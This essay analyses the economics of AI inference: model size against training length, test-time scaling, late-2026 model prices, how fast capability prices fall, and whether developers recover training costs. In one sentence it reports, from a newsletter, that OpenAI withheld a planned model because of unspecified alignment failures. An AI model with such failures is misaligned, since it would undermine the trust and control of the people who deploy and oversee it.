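Longer reasoning is the only change that always makes an answer both slower and more expensive. Each token also costs more once the context is so long that reading it takes more time than the computation. Google charged 50% more for Gemini 3.1 when the context exceeded 200,000 tokens, and Pope guesses that the extra cost begins at roughly that length.

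A larger model can need less compute per token than its total size suggests. Pope cites an older experiment in which a sparse model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters matched an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. The sparse model needed far more memory but only about a quarter of the compute per token. If developers enlarge their models mainly by adding experts, compute per token will rise more slowly than the square-root calculation implies.

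Pope's analysis also weakens Nesov's argument about memory. A provider can put different layers of a model on different racks, so the model doesn't have to fit on one, although each move between racks adds a few milliseconds per token. One of Nesov's readers similarly pointed out that DeepSeek served V3 on 320 chips across 40 servers. Newer racks still help with speed, because all 72 chips can read their parts of the weights at once, compared with eight in an older server. Without enough newer racks, a very large model may be too slow for most users, even if the provider has enough memory to hold it.

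### The case for small models trained for longer

The strongest argument against the third premise is that RL and heavy use both make large models expensive. Every token generated in a rollout or served to a user takes compute in proportion to the model's active parameters. A developer who expects to do a lot of RL and serve a lot of tokens can therefore save money by pretraining a smaller model on much more text than is optimal under Hoffmann's law. In the same lecture, Patel asked how far developers should take this, and Pope worked out a rough answer.

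Pope starts from the rule of thumb that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest where the two are equal. This is exact for x + 1/x but only approximate for many other curves. He assumes it holds here, so pretraining, RL and serving should each take about a third of the lifetime cost.

He then writes down the three costs. Pretraining takes 6N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters, and serving takes 2N. For RL he uses a range of 2N to 6N, because a developer may generate many rollouts without training on them. Generation also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, and he puts its efficiency at about 30%. After dividing by 6N, the three costs are about equal when

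D_pre ≈ 1.5 × D_RL ≈ D_serve

D_pre, D_RL and D_serve are the numbers of tokens in pretraining, RL and serving. Using the first section's count of 8N per RL token and the same 30% efficiency for generation would change the 1.5 to about 2.1, which is a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

Because the model's size cancels out, the amount of use determines how much text to pretrain on. Pope guesses that a frontier model generates 50 million tokens per second and stays in use for two months before a newer one replaces it. That comes to about 200 trillion tokens, so the developer should pretrain on about as many. He also guesses that the model has 100 billion active parameters. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would be pretrained on only 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times fewer. Patel had heard a figure of 150 trillion tokens for a real model, but called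 it poorly sourced.

Training a model on 100 times the text recommended for its size in effect means choosing a model a tenth of the compute-optimal size. For example, pretraining 100 billion parameters on 200 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under Hoffmann's law, the compute-optimal choice for that budget is a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The extra training is not all wasted, because the smaller model needs only a tenth as much compute as the larger one to generate each token.

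How much this matters depends on use. As an illustration, lifetime compute can be written as

6N × D_pre + 8N × D_RL + 2N × D_serve

With 20 trillion tokens of pretraining, 10 trillion of RL and 100 trillion served, compute for pretraining, RL and serving is in the ratio 120 to 80 to 200, so serving is half the total. If users receive only 10 trillion tokens, serving is about 9%. If generation is 30% as efficient as pretraining, serving's share of chip time would be larger, at about 73% in the first case and 21% in the second.

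The table applies this to the two models above. Both receive 10 trillion tokens of RL, and the losses come from the corrected Chinchilla formula.

| Compute in units of 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 billion active parameters, 200 trillion pretraining tokens | 1 trillion active parameters, 20 trillion pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| RL | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Total with 10 trillion tokens served | 1.30 | 2.20 |
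| Total with 100 trillion tokens served | 1.48 | 4.00 |
| Predicted pretraining loss | 1.901 | 1.877 |

With heavy use, the large model takes 2.7 times as much lifetime compute as the small one, compared with 1.7 times with light use. Its predicted loss is 0.023 lower than the small model's, a difference nearly as large as that between Gopher and Chinchilla. The small model could not make up the difference by training on more text, because its penalty for finite size (0.072) is greater than the large model's penalties for finite size and finite data combined (0.060). These predictions go far beyond the models that Hoffmann's team trained. They also assume that the developer can find 200 trillion tokens of useful text, and they do not account for how far RL could narrow the gap.

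A large model with restricted use makes sense when a better answer is worth a lot and the developer doesn't need to serve everyone. This might be true of research inside the company or of a few customers with very valuable problems. Restricting use need not make batches inefficiently small. A developer that serves 10 trillion tokens over two months generates about 1.9 million tokens per second, compared with about 128,000 in Pope's example of an efficient system.

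Uncertainty about demand also favours a larger model than Pope's calculation suggests. He notes that a new model may prove uncompetitive, in which case the developer discards it and serves almost no tokens. A developer who takes this risk into account should expect to serve fewer tokens, and therefore pretrain a larger model on less text for the same pretraining budget.

RL is a reason to build a smaller model, even if the model will have few users. With light use, RL takes 6% of the small model's lifetime compute in the table, but 36% of the large model's. A larger model may also generate tokens more slowly, so fewer RL steps fit into the months available. Nesov raises this problem for RL on older chips. The developer could give the large model fewer RL tokens, but would then lose some of the benefit of its size.

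### Buying more reasoning than the model had in training

The best answers could become expensive even if models stay small, because users can pay for more reasoning. How expensive depends on which kind of scaling applies. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two. In the first, extra compute improves the answer only up to the most that the model used per task in training, so a model trained with RL on rollouts of up to 100,000 tokens would do no better with a million. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps improving beyond that point.

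Tillman sets the limit at the level of compute per task below which 99% of training compute was spent. He doesn't use the longest rollout because a few unusually long ones teach the model little. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling, which is the multiple of the limit at which performance stops improving, and its slope. The slope is the gain beyond the limit relative to what the earlier curve would have predicted.

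Suppose a model scores 60% at the limit and has been gaining 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The old curve predicts a score of 75% with ten times the compute. If the model actually scores 69%, it has gained 9 of the predicted 15 points, so its slope is 0.6. A slope of 0 would mean that compute beyond the limit did not raise the score.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not extrapolate. He thinks developers began to master extrapolation only in the year before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. In many cases he expects either no absolute ceiling or one a thousand to a million times the training limit. Outsiders can't easily check these judgements because developers don't publish how much compute each task used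 in training.

A developer whose model doesn't extrapolate to answers longer than its RL rollouts must pay for long rollouts before it can sell useful long answers, so the RL budget limits how expensive the best answers can be. If the model does extrapolate, customers can buy useful answers longer than any the developer paid for in training, and the most expensive answers could cost far more than the training budget would suggest.

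More reasoning per answer also strengthens Pope's case for small models. If the number of requests stays the same but answers become ten times as long, D_serve grows tenfold. Serving then makes up a larger share of the cost, so a smaller model saves more. The best affordable answer might come from a medium-sized model that reasons for hours. It would be slow and expensive because of the long reasoning, which is not the reason Nesov gives.

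In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), about 8% of cybersecurity tasks needed a budget of more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. The newest models still improved at budgets above 100 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased success rates on software tasks by about 25%, but extra tokens soon stopped helping on a medical benchmark. AISI found that more compute helped most when an agent could check its own work.

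Newer models also gained more than older ones from large budgets in these tests, which is what compute extrapolation would produce. But the newer models may also have had longer rollouts in training, so the tests can't show which kind of scaling caused the difference.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a higher bill can also reflect a larger task. In the AISI tests, models used thousands of tokens on a task that takes an expert a minute and millions on one that takes an hour. They needed at least 30 million for one task that takes about 20 hours. At the current price of OpenAI's top model, 30 million tokens cost $1,200 if the model writes all of them and $12 if they are all earlier context that the provider has stored. A real run would cost something in between, and even $1,200 could be less than the expert's pay for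 those 20 hours.

### Prices and speeds in late 2026

OpenAI sells its current models in two tiers, both released on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. The table gives the standard prices for developers. The OpenAI prices come from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, with September's calculated from the 20% cut it reports. The Google price comes from *AI #188*, an edition of Zvi's weekly newsletter.

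| Model | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced about 1 October 2026 | $2 | $10 |

OpenAI charges four times as much per token for its stronger model as it does for Sol. But Google announced Argon as a frontier model at the same price as Sol. Access to Argon was still very limited when Zvi reported the price, so most customers benefited little from its low price at first.

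The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. OpenAI says Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost per task. Hardwareluxx identifies this Astra as the September version, whose price per token was five times Sol's. If that is correct, the two models probably used similar numbers of tokens per task.

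Astra's own cost per task fell by much more than its price. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in several steps, the November version scored 5.2 points higher than September's at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A 20% price cut alone would leave the cost at 80%. Most of the saving must therefore have come from using fewer tokens or more of the cheaper kinds. OpenAI also cut the price of stored input by 60%, to $0.40 per million tokens. (How fast prices fall over longer periods is the subject of the next section.)

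The comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fits the argument least well. OpenAI says Astra scored 5.5 points higher on the same test at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at "xhigh". IBTimes UK notes that the scores also covered different numbers of tasks, 113 for Fable and 122 for Astra. But even if the true cost gap were much smaller, the result would suggest that differences between developers can matter more than how much a customer spends.

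It also isn't clear which model is best. In early December, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model but was less useful in many ways than its intelligence suggested, and that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. Safety problems can also prevent the release of a stronger model. The same newsletter had reported that in the autumn OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, and released only the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

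There is less evidence about speed, because the reported comparisons give scores and costs but not the time each task took. OpenAI offers both current models in an Ultrafast mode through its developer service, so customers can pay for speed even with the top model. On OpenAI's internal test of longer work assignments, the new Astra also scored 6.2 points higher than the old one with 22% fewer output tokens. At the same speed per token, it would finish its output in 22% less time. The top model therefore doesn't have to be slow by default, although users who pay for the longest reasoning will still have to wait.

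These figures are all prices, which can differ from the cost of serving. In the lecture, Patel's guest argued that competition pushes prices close to cost, because a rival would otherwise undercut them. He recalled output tokens being priced at three to five times the rate of input tokens, and attributed the gap to the inefficiency of generating one token at a time. The ratio is exactly five for every model in the table, which fits his explanation.

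A developer whose model no rival can match faces less competition and can charge well above cost. A developer short of chips might also raise the price to limit demand, as Nesov expected, while one trying to win customers might sell below cost. Astra's fourfold premium over Sol therefore doesn't show that it has four times as many active parameters or costs four times as much to serve. The 20% price cut also doesn't show that serving Astra became 20% cheaper in two months, since OpenAI may have accepted a lower profit to compete.

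## How quickly does an expensive capability become cheap?

The capability price, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a fixed level of performance, has fallen about 13-fold a year on benchmarks since 2023. It reflects the falling price of AI better than list prices do, because developers often keep a model's price unchanged and release a cheaper model that does the same work. Customers don't necessarily save that much, since many move to each new top model or ask for longer answers. A broader index of prices has fallen far more slowly.

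### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

Roodman calculated the 13-fold figure for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought* (2026), using five benchmarks. Two test mathematics (a mock version of AIME and the first three levels of FrontierMath), one tests science (GPQA Diamond), and two consist of chess and other game puzzles. He looked for the cheapest model available at each date that could reach a given score on each benchmark.

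He counted the number of tokens each model used as well as the price per token. A model priced at $10 per million tokens that answers in 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents a question, half as much as a model priced at $2 per million that uses 20,000.

On average, the capability price fell by about 47% a quarter. After four quarters, 0.53⁴ or about 8% of the original price remains, which is the 13-fold fall. The other rates come from the summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, and the quarterly and yearly figures agree:

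| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five benchmarks | 47% | 13 times |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10 times |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 times |
| When a model first reaches the score | 66% | 75 times |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7 times |

The last two rows matter most for a new capability. If the decline slows evenly between them on a logarithmic scale, a result that initially costs $100 would cost about $2.70 after one year and 29 cents after two, so most of the saving in dollars comes within months. But Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article on the research, reports that only three of the five benchmarks showed this fast start.

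Roodman and Bye suggest that the first developer to reach a new level of capability can briefly charge extra for it, until rivals catch up, but they don't test this explanation.

The method also assumes that buyers switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Real customers switch less often, because they have to test the new model and adapt their software to it. Developers may also train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, which lowers the price of reaching a given score more than it lowers the price of useful work. The detailed data covers only three years.

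Comparisons with older technologies need similar care. Roodman and Bye call the fall four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, whose price fell 1.84-fold a year from 2001 to 2025. They are comparing the logarithms of the two rates, so "four times faster" means a fall of about 11.5-fold a year, which is 1.84 to the fourth power. Sequencing is also a fairly uniform product, whereas a benchmark score represents many different services.

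### One score over fifteen months

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They set zero at the score expected from guessing, so 75% means 81.25% of answers correct. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 reached that level at an average cost of $0.30 per question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three models OpenAI released in July 2026, later did so for $0.0004. This is a 725-fold fall, calculated from unrounded costs.

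The summary dates o3 to 31 January 2025, but that is when OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI released o3 itself in April of that year, so the fall took about 15 months instead of nearly 18. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 25-fold in 15 months, so this example is far from typical.

A price cut may explain part of the difference. The programmer Simon Willison reported that OpenAI reduced Luna's price at the end of July to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Input had cost $1 per million tokens at launch. If Roodman's calculation uses the new prices, the cut accounts for roughly a factor of five, and the fall would have been about 145-fold at launch prices.

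### Where the savings come from

The price of a task is roughly

T × 2N × h × m / u

T is the number of tokens the model generates and N is its number of active parameters, so generating the answer takes T × 2N FLOPs. h is the cost of one FLOP on a fully used chip, u is the share of the chip's capacity that the provider uses, and m is the markup, or the price divided by the cost of serving. The formula leaves out input tokens and the extra computation for long contexts. Because improvements in the five factors multiply, each would need to improve only 1.67-fold a year to produce a 13-fold fall in price, if all improved equally.

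**Distillation** reduces N. A developer has a strong model solve many problems, keeps the solutions with correct answers, and trains a smaller model to predict them. The smaller model learns from every token and doesn't have to discover the solutions through its own RL.

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each. That takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them takes another 4.8 × 10²⁰. The total is about a third of the compute needed to pretrain the small model on 20 tokens per parameter. The small model then generates each token with 12.5 times less compute than the large one, and the developer pays for the large model's RL only once.

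There are probably limits to how small and cheap distillation can make a capable model. Epoch AI expects that below some size, a model can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however good the distillation. It also finds heavily distilled models more brittle overall. Because these models tend to do especially well on benchmarks, the price of a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of comparable real work.

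**Training a small model for longer** also reduces N. The corrected Chinchilla formula from the first section shows how much extra text a smaller model needs to match Chinchilla's predicted loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Compute per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 1.3 | 0.5 |
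| 17.5 billion | 30 trillion | 5.3 | 0.25 |
| 8.75 billion | No amount is enough | | 0.125 |

Halving the model's size takes only 30% more training compute, which a developer with many users soon saves by running the smaller model. Halving it again takes much more, and a third halving is impossible because the model's small size alone would keep its loss above the target. With better data and training methods, a later small model can match an earlier large one even at sizes the table rules out.

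**Shorter reasoning** reduces T, though the price per token sometimes rises. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with about 5 million, according to Epoch AI. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

This is still equivalent to a fivefold fall in cost over a year. Epoch AI notes that models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, but that this may partly require larger models. A developer can therefore lower T by raising N, and the customer gains only if the saving in tokens outweighs the increase in model size.

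**Better serving software** raises u and avoids repeated work. With paged attention, a server allocates memory for an answer's context in small blocks as the context grows, instead of reserving enough for the longest possible answer. More answers then fit into one batch, so each read of the weights serves more of them. Other methods compress the stored context or read only part of it.

*How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) describes improvements of this kind. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to write and improve kernels, the low-level programs that run on its chips. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI credits this and broader kernel work with a 20% cut in total serving costs. Its agent software also only adds to the end of an agent's history, as the newsletter Latent Space explains, so the server can reuse its earlier computation instead of rereading the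 whole history at every step.

**Cheaper chips** reduce h, but much more slowly than capability prices fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, somewhat faster growth than the older estimate of 39% in the previous section. If chips improve 1.49-fold and prices fall 13-fold each year, the other factors must account for a nearly ninefold annual improvement.

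Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 after inflation but performs about 200 times as many operations.

Counting only raw operations may understate what newer chips contribute, because serving also depends on memory and on the links between chips. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the year's growth in capacity for serving agents at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. If capacity per dollar outgrew compute per dollar by the same ratio, chips would reduce the cost of serving agents about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold. Even then, most of the 13-fold fall would have to come from other sources.

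### Competition and the first few weeks

**Competition** reduces the markup, m. Luna's price, for example, fell by about 80% within weeks while the model stayed the same. The kernel work that OpenAI described saved only 20%. OpenAI made other improvements too, but unless these were very large, it must also have accepted a lower profit per token.

By Willison's comparison, Luna's new price undercut that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and its input price was a fifth of that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept cutting prices for cheap and mid-range models but held flagship prices steady or cut them more slowly. OpenAI's cut raised the price ratio between its most expensive and cheapest models from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1.

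Companies can cut prices by shrinking their markup only until the price equals the serving cost. Lowering the price from three times the serving cost to that level makes a model three times cheaper, but any further cut means a loss on every answer. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that investors may already be covering such losses, in which case part of the measured price decline comes from a subsidy rather than better technology. He suggested adding the companies' operating losses to the prices. Without public accounts for each model, outsiders could do this only roughly.

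Rivals can also nearly match a leading model at a much lower price soon after its release. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol about a month later. Fable scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and Sol scored 59. The Decoder reported that Sol cost $1.04 per task, about a third as much as Fable.

The gap was smaller in programming. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the index, also has a separate index of coding agents, on which Sol scored slightly higher than Fable and cost about 40% less per task. Three weeks later, OpenAI claimed that Sol beat Fable on the same coding index at less than half the cost. The size of the saving varies with the type of work and the date of measurement.

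The smaller models score lower but cost even less. Before its price cut, Luna cost $0.21 per task at its highest reasoning setting, a fifth of what Sol cost. Terra cost $0.55 and, according to OpenAI, matched the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. But Artificial Analysis found that for every Terra setting, some setting of Luna or Sol gave a better score for no more money or the same score for less.

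Three weeks after releasing its flagship Fable 5.1, Anthropic released a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that Anthropic said the two perform alike on much of the work. The comparison is Anthropic's own and covers only part of what customers do with Fable. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than Opus 5.

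Older capabilities can become faster as well as cheaper. OpenAI claims that Luna performs about as well as frontier models from a year earlier, at 6% of their cost per task and nearly nine times their speed. The claimed 17-fold fall in cost over a year is close to Roodman's estimates for mathematics.

### Does the burden of inference costs last?

Ord worries that a developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. If training costs $1 billion and the model gives 100 billion answers, training adds one cent to the cost of each. If each answer also takes 10 cents of inference, doubling the number of answers cuts the training cost to half a cent per answer but leaves the inference cost at 10 cents. Ord thinks RL helps mainly by making longer reasoning useful, so he expects progress that depends on RL to add a lasting cost to every answer.

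In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts that inference costs recur and can be high at first, but argues that they don't stay high for the same capability. It roughly estimates that they fall 5- to 10-fold each year. If reproducing the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI system able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would cut the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. With a fivefold yearly fall, the job would still cost $2,000 after two years.

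Epoch AI also objects that Ord's analysis of the cost of METR's tasks includes only models that were the best available when they came out. Those models show what it costs to be at the frontier, but not how cheaply a later model could do the same tasks.

Ord and Epoch AI are following different things. Suppose, as an illustration, that running the best model costs $10 per task today and three times as much each year, while the price of any fixed capability falls tenfold a year:

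| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of the day | $10 | $30 | $90 |
| Today's best performance | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Next year's best performance | Not available | $30 | $3 |

Ord's argument applies to the top row, and Epoch AI's to the two below it. A company sorting invoices needs only a fixed level of performance, so its costs fall, while a research group that always needs the best available answer faces rising costs even as each older capability gets cheaper.

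The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes the same tension as model testers see it. Measuring a new reasoning model's best performance is expensive because its results keep improving as testers spend more, but many more people can soon afford that performance.

The two trends can be combined to find what someone with a constant budget gains. Let the cost of the best model rise by a factor g each year and the price of a fixed capability fall by a factor f. After t years, $10 buys the performance that was the best available at time τ, where

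g^τ = f^(t − τ), so τ/t = ln f / (ln f + ln g)

With f = 10 and g = 3, the ratio is 0.68, so someone with a constant budget per task sees progress at about two-thirds of the frontier's speed. If f and g are equal, they see progress at half the frontier's speed.

An economic analysis from November 2025 estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks grew 3- to 18-fold. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost fixed roughly halved the measured rate of progress. The cost of running frontier models still seems to be rising. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) gives $3.14 per Intelligence Index task for Fable 5 and $3.69 for Fable 5.1, an 18% increase.

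Redwood Research offers evidence that progress doesn't depend on increasingly expensive runs. METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, still doubled about every three months when the analysis excluded runs above a given cost ratio. Stricter limits excluded some models, but enough recent ones remained that the trend held.

This is consistent with the calculation for a constant budget because the limits are ratios to what a person would cost, so the limit doubles when a task takes a person twice as long. Redwood also warns that AI systems may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the costs look lower than they are for typical work.

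### Why other measures fall more slowly

Older estimates based on price per token showed an even faster decline than Roodman's. Stanford's AI Index, as reported by PYMNTS, found that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, including 40-fold a year for GPT-4's performance on hard science questions. Epoch AI now considers price per token a less suitable measure because it ignores how many tokens reasoning models use.

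Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a much lower figure using the methods of official price statistics. He collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to estimate each model's quality, θ. He then regressed the logarithm of price on quality and month. The differences between months show how prices changed for models of the same quality.

Over 2025 and 2026, quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, which means they roughly halved each year. When Zhu instead compared each model's price only with its own earlier price, as statistical agencies do for software, the fall was about 10% a year. That method misses most of the improvement because most of the savings come from new models rather than price cuts on old ones.

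Part of the gap between a halving and a 13-fold fall arises because Roodman follows the cheapest model at each capability level, while Zhu's index reflects the whole range on sale. If ten equally good models cost $10 each and one drops to $1, the capability price falls by 90%, but the geometric average of the ten prices falls by only 21%. Most buyers would have to switch models to get the full 90% saving.

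Zhu found that the price of completing a task had stopped falling over the period he could measure, because the number of tokens reasoning models used grew faster than the price per token fell. Roodman also accounts for token use but still finds a steep decline, because a cheap model can reach an old score with little reasoning, even though the typical new model uses more tokens.

| Source | What it measures | Change in a year |
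|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older estimate | Price per token for a fixed score | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
| Roodman | Lowest cost per question for a fixed score | 13 times cheaper |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of a fixed capability, rough estimate | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Price per token across the market | 2.1 times cheaper |
| Zhu, same models only | Price per token of each model | 1.1 times cheaper |
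| Zhu, per completed task | Buyer's cost, including token use | No longer falling |

Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the estimated decline. The index depends on the estimated distances between models, which can change even when the ranking does not. Roodman's figures rest on far fewer benchmarks, and they too would change if a cheap model had learned to match an expensive model's test scores without becoming as capable.

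Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed out that businesses also pay for failed attempts, for software that checks the work, and for a person to approve the result. Suppose a task costs $10 in model use and $10 in checking. If the cost of the model falls 13-fold, the total falls from $20 to $10.77, a saving of less than half. The checking cost falls only if the cheaper model's work also needs less checking.

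## Can developers recover the cost before prices fall?

A developer can charge a high price for a new capability for only a few months before cheaper models catch up. To recover the cost of training in that time, it needs usage to grow very fast or the model to pay off in some other way. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned enough from customers to cover its compute for training and research, but not quite all of its costs. It has since committed to far larger spending, which it can afford only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

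### One-off costs and costs per answer

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every answer. Longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive, so a larger share of the developer's spending grows with the number of requests.

This reduces the advantage of being big. Take two made-up developers that each spend $1 billion on training:

| Inference cost per answer | Average cost with 100 billion answers | Average cost with 10 billion answers | Smaller developer's cost relative to the larger one's |
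|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 2 cents | 11 cents | 5.5 times |
| 10 cents | 11 cents | 20 cents | 1.8 times |
| $1 | $1.01 | $1.10 | 1.09 times |

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) compares the older business model to selling software. Development is expensive and each extra customer costs little to serve, so companies price low to win customers and only a handful survive. If the next hundredfold increase in compute goes into answering requests, Ord expects this structure to change, perhaps enough for smaller companies to compete.

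That conclusion is weaker than the table suggests, because serving also has economies of scale. A provider needs many simultaneous users to fill its batches. Developers also reserve chips years ahead, which makes much of the inference cost fixed in practice. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If demand fell short, answering one more request on idle chips would cost Anthropic almost nothing, so it would have a strong reason to cut prices.

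Anthropic has not shifted its compute spending towards serving customers either. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving took at most 27% of that spending in the first half of 2026, compared with up to 44% a year earlier. About two-thirds went to training, research and internal use. Some of that was also inference, because RL rollouts and employees' use of Claude both involve generating text. Anthropic says demand exceeded its available compute, so serving might have taken a larger share if the company had had more chips.

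### What Ord infers for governance

If most of the extra compute goes to answering requests, a new model will spread more slowly. Once training ends, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of the model. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord thinks the first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than hiring those people. Policymakers and safety researchers could then study such systems before they had large effects on society.

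Stolen or openly released weights would also matter somewhat less, because anyone using them must still pay for inference. But someone who wants only a few dangerous answers, such as ones about chemical or biological weapons, could afford a lot of reasoning on each.

Long reasoning also complicates laws based on training compute. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times the inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The exchange rate between training and inference compute in his scaling essays implies about 32,000 times. He accepts that gains from inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and he doesn't conclude that regulators should drop the thresholds. Regulators could add a lower threshold for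 models trained to reason at length, or test what models can do when given a lot of inference compute.

### An illustrative payback calculation

Suppose a new capability earns a total margin of m in its first quarter, where the margin is revenue minus the cost of serving. Each quarter, the margin per answer falls by a share d and the number of answers grows by a factor v. The total margin in each quarter is then v(1 − d) times that of the quarter before, and the lifetime total is

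m / (1 − v(1 − d))

as long as v(1 − d) is below 1. The table gives the lifetime margin as a multiple of the first quarter's. It borrows its two rates of decline from Roodman's estimates of benchmark prices.

| Fall in margin per answer each quarter | Constant volume | Volume up 50% a quarter | Volume doubling each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66%, as for a newly reached score | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
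| 47%, the average | 2.1 | 4.9 | Grows until volume stops doubling |

At the faster rate, a developer that spent $3 billion training a model would need a first-quarter margin of about $2 billion to recover the cost if volume stayed constant, or about $1 billion if volume doubled each quarter.

The calculation assumes that the margin falls as fast as the price, which requires serving costs to fall at the same rate. Suppose an answer sells for $10 and costs $1.50 to serve. If the price falls 66% a quarter and the serving cost doesn't change, the margin falls from $8.50 in the first quarter to $1.90 in the second, and by the third the price is below the serving cost. The lifetime margin is then 1.2 times the first quarter's. Anthropic says its September models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, cut customers' costs by about 40% and 25% compared with the previous versions "while preserving our margins".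 If that means the same percentage margin, the margin per answer fell as fast as the price.

Roodman also found that the price decline slows with time. At constant volume, this would raise the total margin only from 1.5 to about 1.6 times the first quarter's margin. If volume doubled each quarter, it would raise the margin over the first two years from 3.0 to 4.6 times the first quarter's.

A developer would have longer to earn its margin if customers were slow to switch. It may also sell the cheaper replacement itself and keep part of the revenue the older model loses. Falling prices are one reason use grows, and a developer that holds its price while rivals cut theirs may lose volume.

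### Are customers still paying for the best model?

Ramp, a corporate spending platform, tracks what US businesses pay for AI. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol accounted for 45% of tokens by early September, down from a peak of 53% in August but higher than at the start of July. The newsletter Big Technology reported these figures as shares of AI spending, which overstates the loss of revenue. If a frontier token cost five times as much as any other, the fall from 53% to 45% of tokens would be a fall from 85% to 80% of spending.

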